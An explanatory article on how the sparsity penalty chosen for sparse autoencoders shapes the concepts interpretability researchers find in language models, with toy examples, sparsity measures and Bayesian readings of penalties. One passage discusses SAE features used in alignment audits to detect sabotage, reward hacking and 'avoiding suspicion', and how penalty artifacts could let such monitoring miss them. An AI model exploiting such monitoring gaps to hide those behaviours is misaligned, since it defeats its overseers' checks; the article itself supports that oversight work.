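# Does the sparsity penalty researchers choose decide which concepts they find inside AI models?

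## How sparse autoencoders find concepts, and where the penalty enters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. It describes the activity at one point in the model as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. People or another language model then label each item by looking at the inputs where it is used, with labels such as "Arabic text" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Training needs a rule that rewards descriptions that use few items. Several such rules exist, and they may not all produce the same list.

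### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of them, called an activation. Because the list has a fixed length, we can treat it as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Vision models produce similar lists for patches of an image.

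Researchers usually assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in this space, and that the further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the token "Canada" as an example. Its activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", each multiplied by some strength. A direction of this kind, assumed to exist in the model itself, is called a feature.

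It is unclear how far the hypothesis holds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak one that covers only some concepts. The weak version has decent support, since simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations, and adding a direction to an activation often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. The strong version has counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. An SAE trained on a layer with such features still returns single directions, so some odd results may not be due to the penalty.

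A network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then can't each have their own axis, which makes them harder to find. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition with a tiny network trained to squeeze five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

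The drawback is that features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along its neighbour's direction. This does little harm if the two are rarely active together. Spaces with thousands of dimensions also have far more room than a plane, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

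Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis about large language models. The standard evidence is that individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that perpendicular features produce the same pattern if they are at an angle to the neuron axes. In either case, researchers can't find the directions by examining individual neurons, so they need another method.

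### The autoencoder and its sparsity rules

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$, with one number for each latent. A latent is one unit of the SAE, the method's candidate for a feature. (Many papers use "feature" for both, which hides exactly the gap at issue here.) The decoder multiplies each latent's number by that latent's own direction and adds up the results:

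$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the directions, and together they form the dictionary. It is usually much larger than the number of dimensions: Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. The function $\sigma$ is in the simplest case a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training then adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large collection of activations:

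$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty $S$, weighted by $\lambda$. A good code for "Canada" would have non-zero entries for a few latents and zeros everywhere else.

The natural choice for $S$ is L0, the number of non-zero entries in the code. But neural networks learn by following gradients, and L0 has none to follow, because a small change to an entry, such as from 2.0 to 1.9, leaves the count the same. The common sparsity rules get around this problem in different ways.

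The oldest of them for language models pairs a ReLU with the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute sizes of the entries. L1 has a usable gradient, but it penalizes how strongly a latent is active as well as whether it is active, so it makes the values of active latents too small (shrinkage). Halving every code and doubling every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers fix the length of each direction at one.

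TopK drops the penalty term. Instead, it keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced BatchTopK in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. It keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs, an average of $k$ per input, so different inputs can use different numbers of latents. In one of their SAEs, some inputs used a single latent and others used more than 80.

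JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, setting values below the threshold to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained the thresholds with a penalty on L0, the number of nonzero latents. The expected count changes smoothly as a threshold moves, even though the count for any one input jumps, so they could get a gradient by averaging over many inputs.

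Here, "sparsity penalty" refers to all four, including hard limits. They are a small sample of the options, and researchers in the wider literature have compared fifteen measures of sparsity. Choosing a penalty also means assuming something about what codes look like before seeing the data.

### Why reconstruction cannot choose the directions

If $\lambda$ is zero and nothing limits the number of active latents, we can't tell from good reconstruction which directions are right. A two-dimensional example is enough to show why.

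Let one feature lie along the horizontal axis and another along the vertical. Take three kinds of activation: $(3,0)$, where only the first feature is active; $(0,2)$, where only the second is; and $(3,2)$, where both are. A dictionary containing the two true axes rebuilds all three exactly. But so does any other pair of perpendicular axes, because every point in a plane has coordinates on every such pair. The general version is a one-line calculation, which *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) sets out for linear autoencoders. If the columns of a decoder $W$ are perpendicular and of length one, and $Q$ is any rotation, then the turned decoder $W' = WQ$ satisfies

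$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top},$$

so the reconstructions are identical for every input, while the codes differ. The latents of an SAE cannot go negative, which looks as if it might block the trick. It doesn't, because an SAE has latents to spare: four of them, pointing both ways along each turned axis, again rebuild every point in the plane.

On the true axes, $(3,0)$ has one nonzero coordinate. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates of about 2.12 and −2.12, so it has two nonzero coordinates and its L1 rises from 3 to 4.24. Both measures also rise for $(0,2)$. Sparsity therefore distinguishes between rotations that reconstruct the data equally well, and it favors the true axes as long as the features often occur alone. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) draws the same contrast with principal component analysis, the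 classical method for compressing data, whose loss does not change under such rotations. Choosing among the rotations therefore requires some preference beyond reconstruction. Sparsity is the preference that defines an SAE, but there are others, such as the statistical independence used in independent component analysis.

The form of the penalty can matter even here. Let both features be active on a share $p$ of the inputs, and split the remaining inputs evenly between $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Among perpendicular pairs, the serious rival to the true axes is a pair with one axis running straight through $(3,2)$, since that makes the combined point cheap to describe. The average costs are:

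| | True axes | One axis through (3,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average L0 | $1 + p$ | $2 - p$ |
| Average L1 | $2.5 + 2.5p$ | $3.47 + 0.14p$ |

L0 favours the true axes until $p$ reaches 0.5, while L1 favours them only until about 0.41. Between those values, the two penalties favour different directions for the same data, even though both directions allow perfect reconstruction. Above 0.5, both penalties favour the wrong directions. At $p = 1$, no penalty could help, because, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, reconstruction cannot reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions.

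This example is contrived, with strengths that never vary and only two axes, but the failure also occurs elsewhere. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (2026) proves that for certain sparse data, the true axes are not a stationary point of the L1 loss, so some small rotation away from them lowers it.

Allowing more latents does not obviously fix the problem in this example either. With a third latent, each of the three points can have its own direction, at an average L0 of exactly one. That dictionary is sparser than the true one, but it includes a latent for the combination, which is not one of the two features that generated the data. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing latents densely in every direction, but would reveal no structure.

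Even when the dictionary is fixed, sparsity does not always determine the code. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constructs two encoders that share a dictionary, activate at most $k$ latents and meet the same error bound, but produce different codes. Sparsity therefore narrows the choice a great deal, but how much depends on the data.

### What a penalty might change

The results of two penalties can differ in three distinct ways: how strong a latent is, which latents are active, and which directions the dictionary contains.

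A difference in strength matters least. If the "country" latent has strength 5 on "Canada" under one penalty and 4 under another, a person who looks through the inputs would give it the same label both times. A difference in which latents are active matters more. If a stricter rule sets the "starts with C" latent to zero on "Canada", anyone collecting the inputs that activate that latent gets a different collection, and may form a different idea of what the latent stands for. If the dictionary itself differs, the "country" direction may have tilted towards "North America", or there may be no "country" latent at all.

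JumpReLU was developed to separate whether a latent is active from how strongly it is active. Its threshold determines which latents are active without changing the strength of those that are. It is less clear whether this also protects the decoder's directions. Under all four rules, the orientation of these directions affects the loss only through the reconstruction error, so no penalty acts on it directly. The penalty still affects it indirectly by limiting which latents are available to rebuild an input, because training then adjusts the directions of the available latents to make up for the missing ones.

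Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this in a toy model whose true features they knew. They built activations from five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average, and made one feature tend to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. This tighter sparsity budget alone made the latents for the other four features each absorb part of the feature they were all correlated with.

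The title question therefore has at least three possible answers. The penalty might only reveal structure already in the model, in which case any sensible rule would find the same features, with differences only in strength and noise. It might instead select among real structures. For example, a model could represent "country" and "North America" separately and also treat North American countries as a group. One penalty would bring out the separate concepts and another the group, and both lists would be accurate. Or the penalty might create artifacts, latents whose form comes from the method and matches no structure in the model, like the blended latents in the toy experiment.

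Different latents in the same SAE could fall under different answers, and it is hard to know which answer applies to a given latent because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Getting the same result with different penalties is some evidence for the first answer, which is why Barez and colleagues recommend looking for findings that hold across SAE variants. That evidence is limited, because in the two-dimensional example L0 and L1 led to the same wrong axes whenever the features occurred together more than half the time. Different results are consistent with both the second and third answers, and separating those takes an independent test of whether the model uses the direction in question.

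People already rely on these latents to check how models behave. In the February 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists SAE features among the practical tools it tried out in its alignment assessment, which looks for problems such as sabotage and reward hacking. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives example labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". Suppose a reviewer sees no activity on "avoiding suspicion" during a test. If the penalty only understates how strongly latents activate, the reviewer can correct for it. If it switches the latent off on half the inputs where the feature is present, the inactivity is much weaker evidence that the feature is absent. If the direction is a blend of two features, the label was wrong from the start.

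Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that simpler methods often do better when researchers already know which concept to look for, and that the strength of SAEs is in finding concepts nobody had specified. The risk is greatest when SAEs are used this way, because researchers have no prior description of the concept that would help them notice the penalty has distorted it.

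## Measures of sparsity and how they disagree

A sparsity penalty ranks codes by how sparse they are, but it is not always obvious which of two codes is sparser. For example, (0, 0, 5, 5) and (1, 1, 1, 7) both add up to 10, but the first has more zeros and the second has more of its total in a single entry. Researchers in signal processing, who also look for compact descriptions of data, use dozens of measures that handle such cases differently. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) proposed six criteria that a good measure should meet and tested fifteen common measures against them.

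### Six criteria from the study of inequality

The criteria come from economics. In a sparse code, a few entries hold most of the total, much as a few people hold most of the wealth in an unequal society, so a measure of inequality can also measure sparsity. Four criteria go back to a 1920 paper on unequal incomes by the economist Hugh Dalton. Rickard and a co-author added the other two in 2004. In the table, $c$ is a code with no negative entries, $\alpha$ is any positive number, and $S$ is a measure that rises as codes get sparser.

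| Criterion | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving some amount from a larger entry to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity | $S(\ldots, c_i-\alpha, \ldots, c_j+\alpha, \ldots) < S(c)$ when $c_i > c_j$ and $\alpha < (c_i-c_j)/2$ |
| Scaling | Multiplying every entry by the same number changes nothing | $S(\alpha c) = S(c)$ |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to every entry lowers sparsity, unless all entries are equal | $S(c+\alpha) < S(c)$ |
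| Cloning | Joining a code to an exact copy of itself changes nothing | $S(c, c) = S(c)$ |
| Bill Gates | Once an entry is large enough, making it larger raises sparsity | For each $i$ some $\beta > 0$ gives $S(\ldots, c_i+\beta+\alpha, \ldots) > S(\ldots, c_i+\beta, \ldots)$ for every $\alpha$ |
| Babies | Adding an entry of zero raises sparsity | $S(c, 0) > S(c)$ |

Some of these are disputed. Dalton thought that multiplying everyone's income should reduce inequality, and later economists replaced his rule with Scaling. Hurley and Rickard call Cloning "somewhat controversial", but defend it on the grounds that a measure should converge to some value as we draw more entries from the same distribution.

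The last two criteria follow from the first four. To prove Bill Gates, we first move the same fraction of every other entry to the largest one. This is Robin Hood in reverse, so sparsity rises. We then multiply the whole code to return the other entries to their original sizes, which leaves sparsity unchanged, by Scaling. Only the largest entry has grown, and sparsity has risen. A similar argument that also uses Cloning proves Babies.

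### Which measures pass

The fifteen measures include L0, L1, variants of both, three kinds of entropy and several ratios. The table below lists the ones that matter most for SAEs, written so that a higher value means a sparser code. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $N$ is the number of entries.

| Measure | Formula | Criteria it fails |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of zeros | Robin Hood, Rising Tide, Cloning, Bill Gates |
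| L1 | $-\sum c_j$ | all except Rising Tide |
| Log | $-\sum \log(1+c_j^2)$ | all except Rising Tide |
| Tanh | $-\sum \tanh((a c_j)^b)$ | Scaling, Cloning, Bill Gates, Babies |
| Kurtosis | $\sum c_j^4 / (\sum c_j^2)^2$ | Robin Hood, Cloning, Babies |
| Hoyer | $(\sqrt{N} - \mathrm{L1}/\mathrm{L2}) / (\sqrt{N}-1)$ | Cloning |
| Gini | given below | none |

L1 fails the Robin Hood criterion. Moving 1 from the largest entry of the code (0, 1, 3, 5) to the second entry gives (0, 2, 3, 4). The new code is more even, so its sparsity should be lower, but L1 is 9 for both. L0 doesn't change either, since each code has one zero.

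L0 meets the Babies criterion only because Hurley and Rickard count zeros. SAE researchers count non-zero entries instead, and adding an unused latent doesn't change that count, so their version of L0 meets only the Scaling criterion.

The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, does register the change. Sort the entries from smallest to largest and write $c_{(k)}$ for the one in position $k$. Then

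$$G(c) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\mathrm{L1}} \cdot \frac{N-k+\tfrac{1}{2}}{N}.$$

The index weights each entry's share of the total by rank, from close to one for the smallest entry to close to zero for the largest, so it falls as the small entries' share grows. It is zero when all entries are equal and approaches one when a single entry out of many makes up the whole total. For (0, 1, 3, 5) it is 0.47, and after the transfer it is 0.36.

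Hurley and Rickard concluded in their 2008 preprint that only the Gini index meets all six criteria, but in the 2009 journal version, *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, they list a second measure that does, the pq-mean. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, Diao and colleagues (2023) proved that the PQ Index, which is based on a ratio of two norms, also meets all six. Its simplest form is $1 - \mathrm{L1}/(\sqrt{N}\,\mathrm{L2})$, which ranks codes of equal length exactly as the Hoyer measure does. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (2016) describes a family of measures that meet all six criteria, including the Gini index.

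The six criteria rule out many measures, but those that pass can still rank the same codes differently. The Gini index and the PQ Index both meet all six. For the two codes at the start of this section, the Gini index is higher for (0, 0, 5, 5) than for (1, 1, 1, 7), at 0.50 against 0.45, so the first code is sparser by that measure. The second is sparser by the PQ Index, which is 0.29 for the first code and 0.31 for the second.

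### One activation, two explanations

These disagreements can change how an SAE explains an activation. Take the activation (2, 2, 0, 0) and a dictionary of five directions, all of length one. Two of them, $e_1$ and $e_2$, point along the first two axes. Two more, $-e_3$ and $-e_4$, point backwards along the other two axes. The fifth is $d = (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1)$, which lies between $e_1$ and $e_2$ with a slight tilt. This dictionary can rebuild the activation exactly in two ways:

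$$(2,2,0,0) = 2e_1 + 2e_2,$$
$$(2,2,0,0) \approx 2.857\,d + 0.286\,(-e_3) + 0.286\,(-e_4).$$

Suppose this is the activation for "Canada", where $e_1$ stands for "country" and $e_2$ for "North America". In the first explanation, both concepts are present at equal strength. In the second, one latent accounts for nearly all of the activation, and a person would probably label it "North American country". The two weak latents only cancel the small amounts that $d$ adds along the third and fourth axes.

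| Measure | $e_1$ and $e_2$ | $d$ and two corrections | Sparser explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (non-zero entries, lower is sparser) | 2 | 3 | first |
| L1 (lower is sparser) | 4 | 3.43 | second |
| Log (lower is sparser) | 3.22 | 2.37 | second |
| Tanh with $a=b=1$ (lower is sparser) | 1.93 | 1.55 | second |
| Kurtosis (higher is sparser) | 0.50 | 0.96 | second |
| Hoyer (higher is sparser) | 0.66 | 0.85 | second |
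| Gini (higher is sparser) | 0.60 | 0.70 | second |

The L1 penalty is lower for the second explanation because it adds up the distance travelled along each direction. Reaching (2, 2, 0, 0) along two perpendicular axes takes 4 units, while $d$ leads there almost in a straight line. A direction this close to two others also breaks the conditions under which L1 is guaranteed to find the code with the fewest active latents.

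The tanh result depends on the activation's strength. If we double the activation to (4, 4, 0, 0), the totals become 2.00 for the first explanation and 2.03 for the second, so the first now has the lower tanh total, even though the two concepts are the same. The log measure also switches, but only at about 16 times the original strength. L1 fails Scaling too, but it never switches here because both of its totals grow in proportion.

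L0 favors the first explanation only if the reconstruction has to be exact. The latent $d$ alone, at strength 2.8, leaves a squared error of 0.16, which is 2% of the activation's squared length. If the loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times L0, it is $0.16 + \lambda$ for $d$ alone and $2\lambda$ for the first explanation, so L0 favors the blend too when $\lambda$ is above 0.16. Likewise, the best code under a TopK rule uses $d$ if $k$ is 1, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ if $k$ is 2.

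None of these measures depends on what the model stores, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is true of it, even though six of the seven agree. If the model stores "country" and "North America" separately, the first explanation is right, and the Gini index rates the wrong one as sparser despite meeting every criterion. If the model instead has its own direction for North American countries, and that direction is $d$, L0 rates the wrong one as sparser.

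### How dependence on scale affects training

L1's failure on Scaling is the reason early SAEs kept every decoder direction at length one. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described an alternative. The team let the directions have any length but multiplied each latent's activation $f_i$ by the length of its direction in the penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W_{dec,i}\|_2.$$

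Halving an activation and doubling the length of its direction leaves this product unchanged, so the SAE gains nothing by doing so. The team thought this penalty was the most important change to their earlier method. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, uses the same penalty and treats the product as the latent's activation. A latent's reported activation in such an SAE therefore already includes the length of its direction.

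The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on the size of the model's activations. If every activation doubles, the squared error becomes four times as large but L1 only doubles, so the same $\lambda$ has half the relative effect. Anthropic therefore rescales each dataset to a standard average length, so that a given $\lambda$ has the same effect for models of different sizes. Using a measure that meets Scaling would not avoid this problem. L0 doesn't change when the activations double, so an L0 penalty loses even more of its relative weight. TopK avoids the problem because it has no $\lambda$.

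### Sparse for each input or for each latent

The codes from a dataset form a table with a row for each input and a column for each latent. L0 counts the non-zero entries in a row. Researchers call the share of non-zero entries in a column the latent's density or frequency. The average L0 equals the sum of all the latents' densities, but the distribution of L0 across inputs can look very different from the distribution of density across latents.

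In *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, Farrell trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on the small language model GPT-2. One had an average L0 of 13.76, so its average latent was active on about 0.06% of tokens. Yet Farrell found a latent in one of these SAEs that was active on 99.2% of tokens. L0 barely reflects such a latent, because it adds only one to the L0 of each input. But the latent is hard to label from the inputs that activate it, because nearly every input does.

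Conversely, inputs don't necessarily have sparse codes just because each latent is rarely active. If each latent were active on only one input in a thousand, but it were the same input for all of them, that input's code would be completely dense.

The same formula can measure either direction. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, trained autoencoders whose latents respond to products of pairs of activation entries. They applied a version of the Hoyer measure to each latent across $n$ samples:

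$$\frac{\mathrm{L1}/\mathrm{L2} - 1}{\sqrt{n}-1}.$$

This is zero if the latent is active on a single sample and one if it is equally active on all of them, so training pushes it down. Each latent also learns an offset, which the formula subtracts first, so a latent can have a resting level other than zero. An earlier paper on the method, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), has the number of latents in place of $n$, which is the normalization for a single input's code. Both papers give the same reason for choosing Hoyer. Shrinking the activations always lowers L1, and some latents may die, meaning they stop activating. A measure that ignores overall size does not reward smaller activations.

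### Why the best measure may not be the best penalty

The Gini index meets every criterion, but this does not show that researchers should train SAEs with it. The criteria concern what happens to a measure when we edit a list of numbers, for example by moving an amount from one entry to another. An SAE instead has to choose between codes that rebuild the same activation, and these often have different totals, such as 4 and 3.43 in the "Canada" example. The criteria also do not involve the dictionary or the model the activation came from.

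A measure can also meet all six criteria and still miss the kind of sparsity that someone cares about. In *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph*, Goswami, Murthy and Das (2016) considered a ring of 1,000 nodes, each connected only to its two neighbours. The ring is very sparse, with 1,000 of a possible 499,500 connections. But every node has the same number of connections, so the Gini index of the connection counts is zero. The Gini index of an SAE's latent densities would also be zero if every latent were active on exactly 0.1% of tokens. Goswami and colleagues changed the formula to compare each node's connections with the number it could have had. Their new index correctly rates the ring as sparse, but it meets most, not all, of the six criteria.

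A good measure can also be hard to optimize. Hurley and Rickard tested their measures on lists of zeros and ones and found that kurtosis hardly rises until almost every entry is zero, so it gives training little guidance before then. The Gini index differs less between explanations when the dictionary is large. If we add unused latents to the "Canada" example until there are 5,000, the two explanations score 0.9996 and 0.9997. Their order is unchanged, but the difference has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.0001, and $\lambda$ would have to grow with the dictionary to compensate. L1 is much easier to optimize. If the dictionary is fixed, standard methods can quickly find the lowest-L1 code that rebuilds an activation.

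SAE researchers therefore often use one measure for training and another for evaluation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a standard setup in which researchers train with L1 but report L0. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the Gini index to check whether a latent's effect is concentrated on a few words in the model's vocabulary. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) applies Gini and Hoyer to a language model's own activations, where counting zeros doesn't help because almost no entries are exactly zero.

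Tanh shows how little the criteria predict about training. Researchers at Anthropic took the idea from Hurley and Rickard because tanh levels off, so it pushes weak activations towards zero about as hard as L1 does but barely shrinks strong ones. They reported in *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) that SAEs with this penalty had a better trade-off between L0 and how well the language model performed with the reconstructed activations, often by a wide margin. However, the latents were much harder to interpret. Many more of them were active on a large share of inputs, sometimes over 10%, and the team couldn't fix this by adjusting the penalty.

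They suspected that L1 might work partly because it penalizes strong activations, even though this sensitivity to strength is a flaw when L1 is used to measure sparsity. But if the simplest version of this theory were right, a strong enough tanh penalty should have removed the high-frequency latents, and it didn't. Farrell also tried a tanh penalty, on GPT-2, and saw no high-frequency latents.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) returned to tanh in a different setup, which combines it with JumpReLU thresholds, multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, and adds a small penalty that keeps latents from dying. A user outside the company recommended this method in the post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*. Tanh meets the same two criteria in both setups, so the difference must come from something else in the training.

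Researchers can easily credit a sparsity measure with improvements that came from other changes made at the same time. Farrell's main penalty was a smooth approximation of L0. Compared with an existing SAE trained with L1, one of the new SAEs had 6% lower L0, about 30% lower reconstruction error, and 94 dead latents instead of 3,777. But Farrell had also added a penalty on latents that were active too rarely. Without it, at least half the latents died and the reconstruction error was several times higher, much as with L1 alone.

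Only about 10% of the latents in one of Farrell's SAEs had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.9) in the SAE trained with an L1 penalty. But much of this mismatch may have nothing to do with switching from L1, because Farrell got roughly similar numbers when comparing two of the non-L1 SAEs with each other.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) tested two additions to TopK SAEs for vision models. One penalizes the ratio of L1 to L2, the quantity behind the Hoyer measure, and the other applies an L1 penalty only to the latents that TopK leaves out for a given image. In all 18 combinations of three vision models, two image collections and three values of $k$, the ratio penalty gave better reconstruction, while the L1 penalty gave a higher score for monosemanticity, meaning how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other. On one model, the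 average monosemanticity score was 0.35 with TopK alone, 0.41 with the ratio penalty and 0.47 with the L1 penalty.

L1 worked well here, although it should have been the worse choice by Hurley and Rickard's criteria, because Jacquier and colleagues applied it only to the latents that TopK had not selected. When they extended it to the selected latents, reconstruction got worse much faster as they raised $\lambda$, and the best monosemanticity score was lower.

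They also compared latents at the same position in two SAEs that started from identical random values, one trained with the restricted L1 penalty and one without. In the example they show, the latent stands for the same concept in both SAEs, but the images that activate it are much more alike in the SAE trained with the penalty.

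## The penalty as an assumption about the data

The activation for "Canada" had two exact explanations, and one was sparser under L1 and the other under L0. One way to understand such differences is to treat each penalty as a prior, which is a guess, made before seeing the data, about which codes are likely. A few lines of algebra turn a penalty into a prior and reveal assumptions that are hard to see in the loss, although the same penalty can correspond to more than one prior.

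### From a loss to a probability

Suppose an activation $x$ comes from a code $z$ through a fixed dictionary $W$, with some random noise added, so that $x = Wz + \varepsilon$. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension, the probability of the activation given the code falls with the squared error:

$$p(x \mid z) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - Wz\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

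Now let the prior probability of a code fall with its penalty, $p(z) \propto \exp(-\beta S(z))$, where $\beta$ sets how steeply. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the code given the activation is proportional to the product of the two. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives

$$\|x - Wz\|_2^2 + 2\sigma^2\beta\, S(z) + \text{constant}.$$

This is the SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. The code that minimizes it is the most probable code given the activation, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Doubling $\lambda$ can mean assuming twice the noise variance or a prior twice as steep, and the loss is the same either way.

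The argument goes back to Olshausen and Field's work on sparse coding in the 1990s. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) set it out in full for SAEs in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. The argument fits SAEs only approximately. An SAE learns its dictionary, which the derivation holds fixed, and its encoder produces a code in one pass instead of searching for the most probable one. The encoder's form also limits which codes it can produce, which adds further assumptions.

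For L1, the matching prior on each latent is a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. SAE latents can't be negative, so only the right half applies. The two explanations of "Canada" had L1 totals of 4 and 3.43. Both rebuild the activation exactly, so only the prior makes one more probable than the other. With $\beta = 1$, the second is $e^{0.57}$, or about 1.8, times as probable as the first.

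L0 corresponds to a limit of the spike-and-slab prior. Under this prior, a latent is exactly zero with probability $1 - \pi$ (the spike). Otherwise, its strength comes from a broad distribution $g$ (the slab). Relative to a code of zeros, a code then costs

$$2\sigma^2\left[\,\mathrm{L0}\cdot\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \;-\; \sum_{\text{active } j}\log g(z_j)\right].$$

As the noise shrinks and active latents become rarer, with $2\sigma^2\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$ held equal to $\lambda$, the slab term vanishes. This leaves a penalty of $\lambda$ times L0, which doesn't depend on how strong the active latents are. If each latent is active 1% of the time, each additional active latent makes a code 99 times less probable, before we count the strengths. That favors the first explanation of "Canada", which uses two latents instead of three.

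Using TopK amounts to assuming that every code with at most $k$ active latents is equally probable in advance and that every other code has probability zero. With L1 or L0, the SAE can activate another latent if doing so improves reconstruction enough, but with TopK it can't exceed $k$ however much reconstruction would improve. If $k$ is 32 and an activation contains 33 features, the SAE has to leave one out or blend it into another.

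### Codes drawn from the L1 prior are not sparse

A Laplace distribution is continuous, so the probability of drawing exactly zero from it is nil. Its draws are not even close to sparse. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, calculated what happens if we keep only the largest entries of a long list of Laplace draws. If we keep a share $\kappa$ of the entries, the rest hold this share of the total squared size:

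$$1 - \kappa\left(1 + \ln\tfrac{1}{\kappa} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^2\right).$$

If an SAE's codes followed a Laplace prior, keeping the largest 10% of values would leave out 40% of the total squared size, and keeping the largest 1% would leave out 84%. An SAE with 24,576 latents and a $k$ of 32 keeps one latent in 768, so those 32 latents would hold about 4% of the total squared size.

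The best code under an L1 penalty still has many zeros, because the peak of a distribution can look very different from a typical draw. L1 has a sharp corner at zero, so raising a latent from zero immediately adds $\lambda$ per unit to the penalty. If raising it reduces the error by less than that, the latent stays at zero.

Gribonval and colleagues studied compressed sensing, which means rebuilding a long signal from a smaller number of measurements. They found that for Laplace data, even the strongest known guarantees for L1 are no better than those for always answering zero. L1 works best on signals in which most entries are exactly zero, whatever the sizes of the others, and the Laplace prior that L1 assumes would almost never produce such signals.

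The Laplace prior also uses one parameter to control both how rarely a unit is active and how strong it is when active. This coupling causes shrinkage under L1. *Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery* (Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio, 2012) objects to the shared parameter and uses a spike-and-slab prior instead, with one parameter for how often each unit is active and two more for the mean and spread of its strength.

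On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled images, a classifier trained on the resulting features was right 78.3% of the time. Earlier researchers had reached 78.8% with ordinary sparse coding, and both results had a margin of error of 0.9 points. The more realistic prior therefore made no clear difference on this test. It may still have led to different features, because two quite different dictionaries can support equally good classification.

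### Whether a penalty is really a prior

The usual reading of L1 as a Laplace prior is only one possibility, as Gribonval (2011) argued in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* A problem with noise can sensibly be answered with either the most probable value or the average of all possible values, weighted by their probability. The average gives the lowest expected squared error. Gribonval proved that for any prior, this average is also the solution to a penalized least squares problem, but the penalty is generally not the negative logarithm of the prior.

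Consider a latent that is 0 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1, observed with Gaussian noise of variance 1. If we observe 2, the probability that the true value is 3 is about one third, so the most probable value is 0 and the average is about 1. Some penalty gives this average as its solution. If we read that penalty as minus the log of a prior, we will conclude that values between 0 and 3 are possible, although the true prior rules them out. *Bayesian $l_0$-regularized Least Squares* (2017) gives a way to find the penalty whose solution matches the average. Gribonval and Machart (2013), in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*, extended the result that such a penalty exists from removing noise to general linear problems, which are closer to coding with a dictionary.

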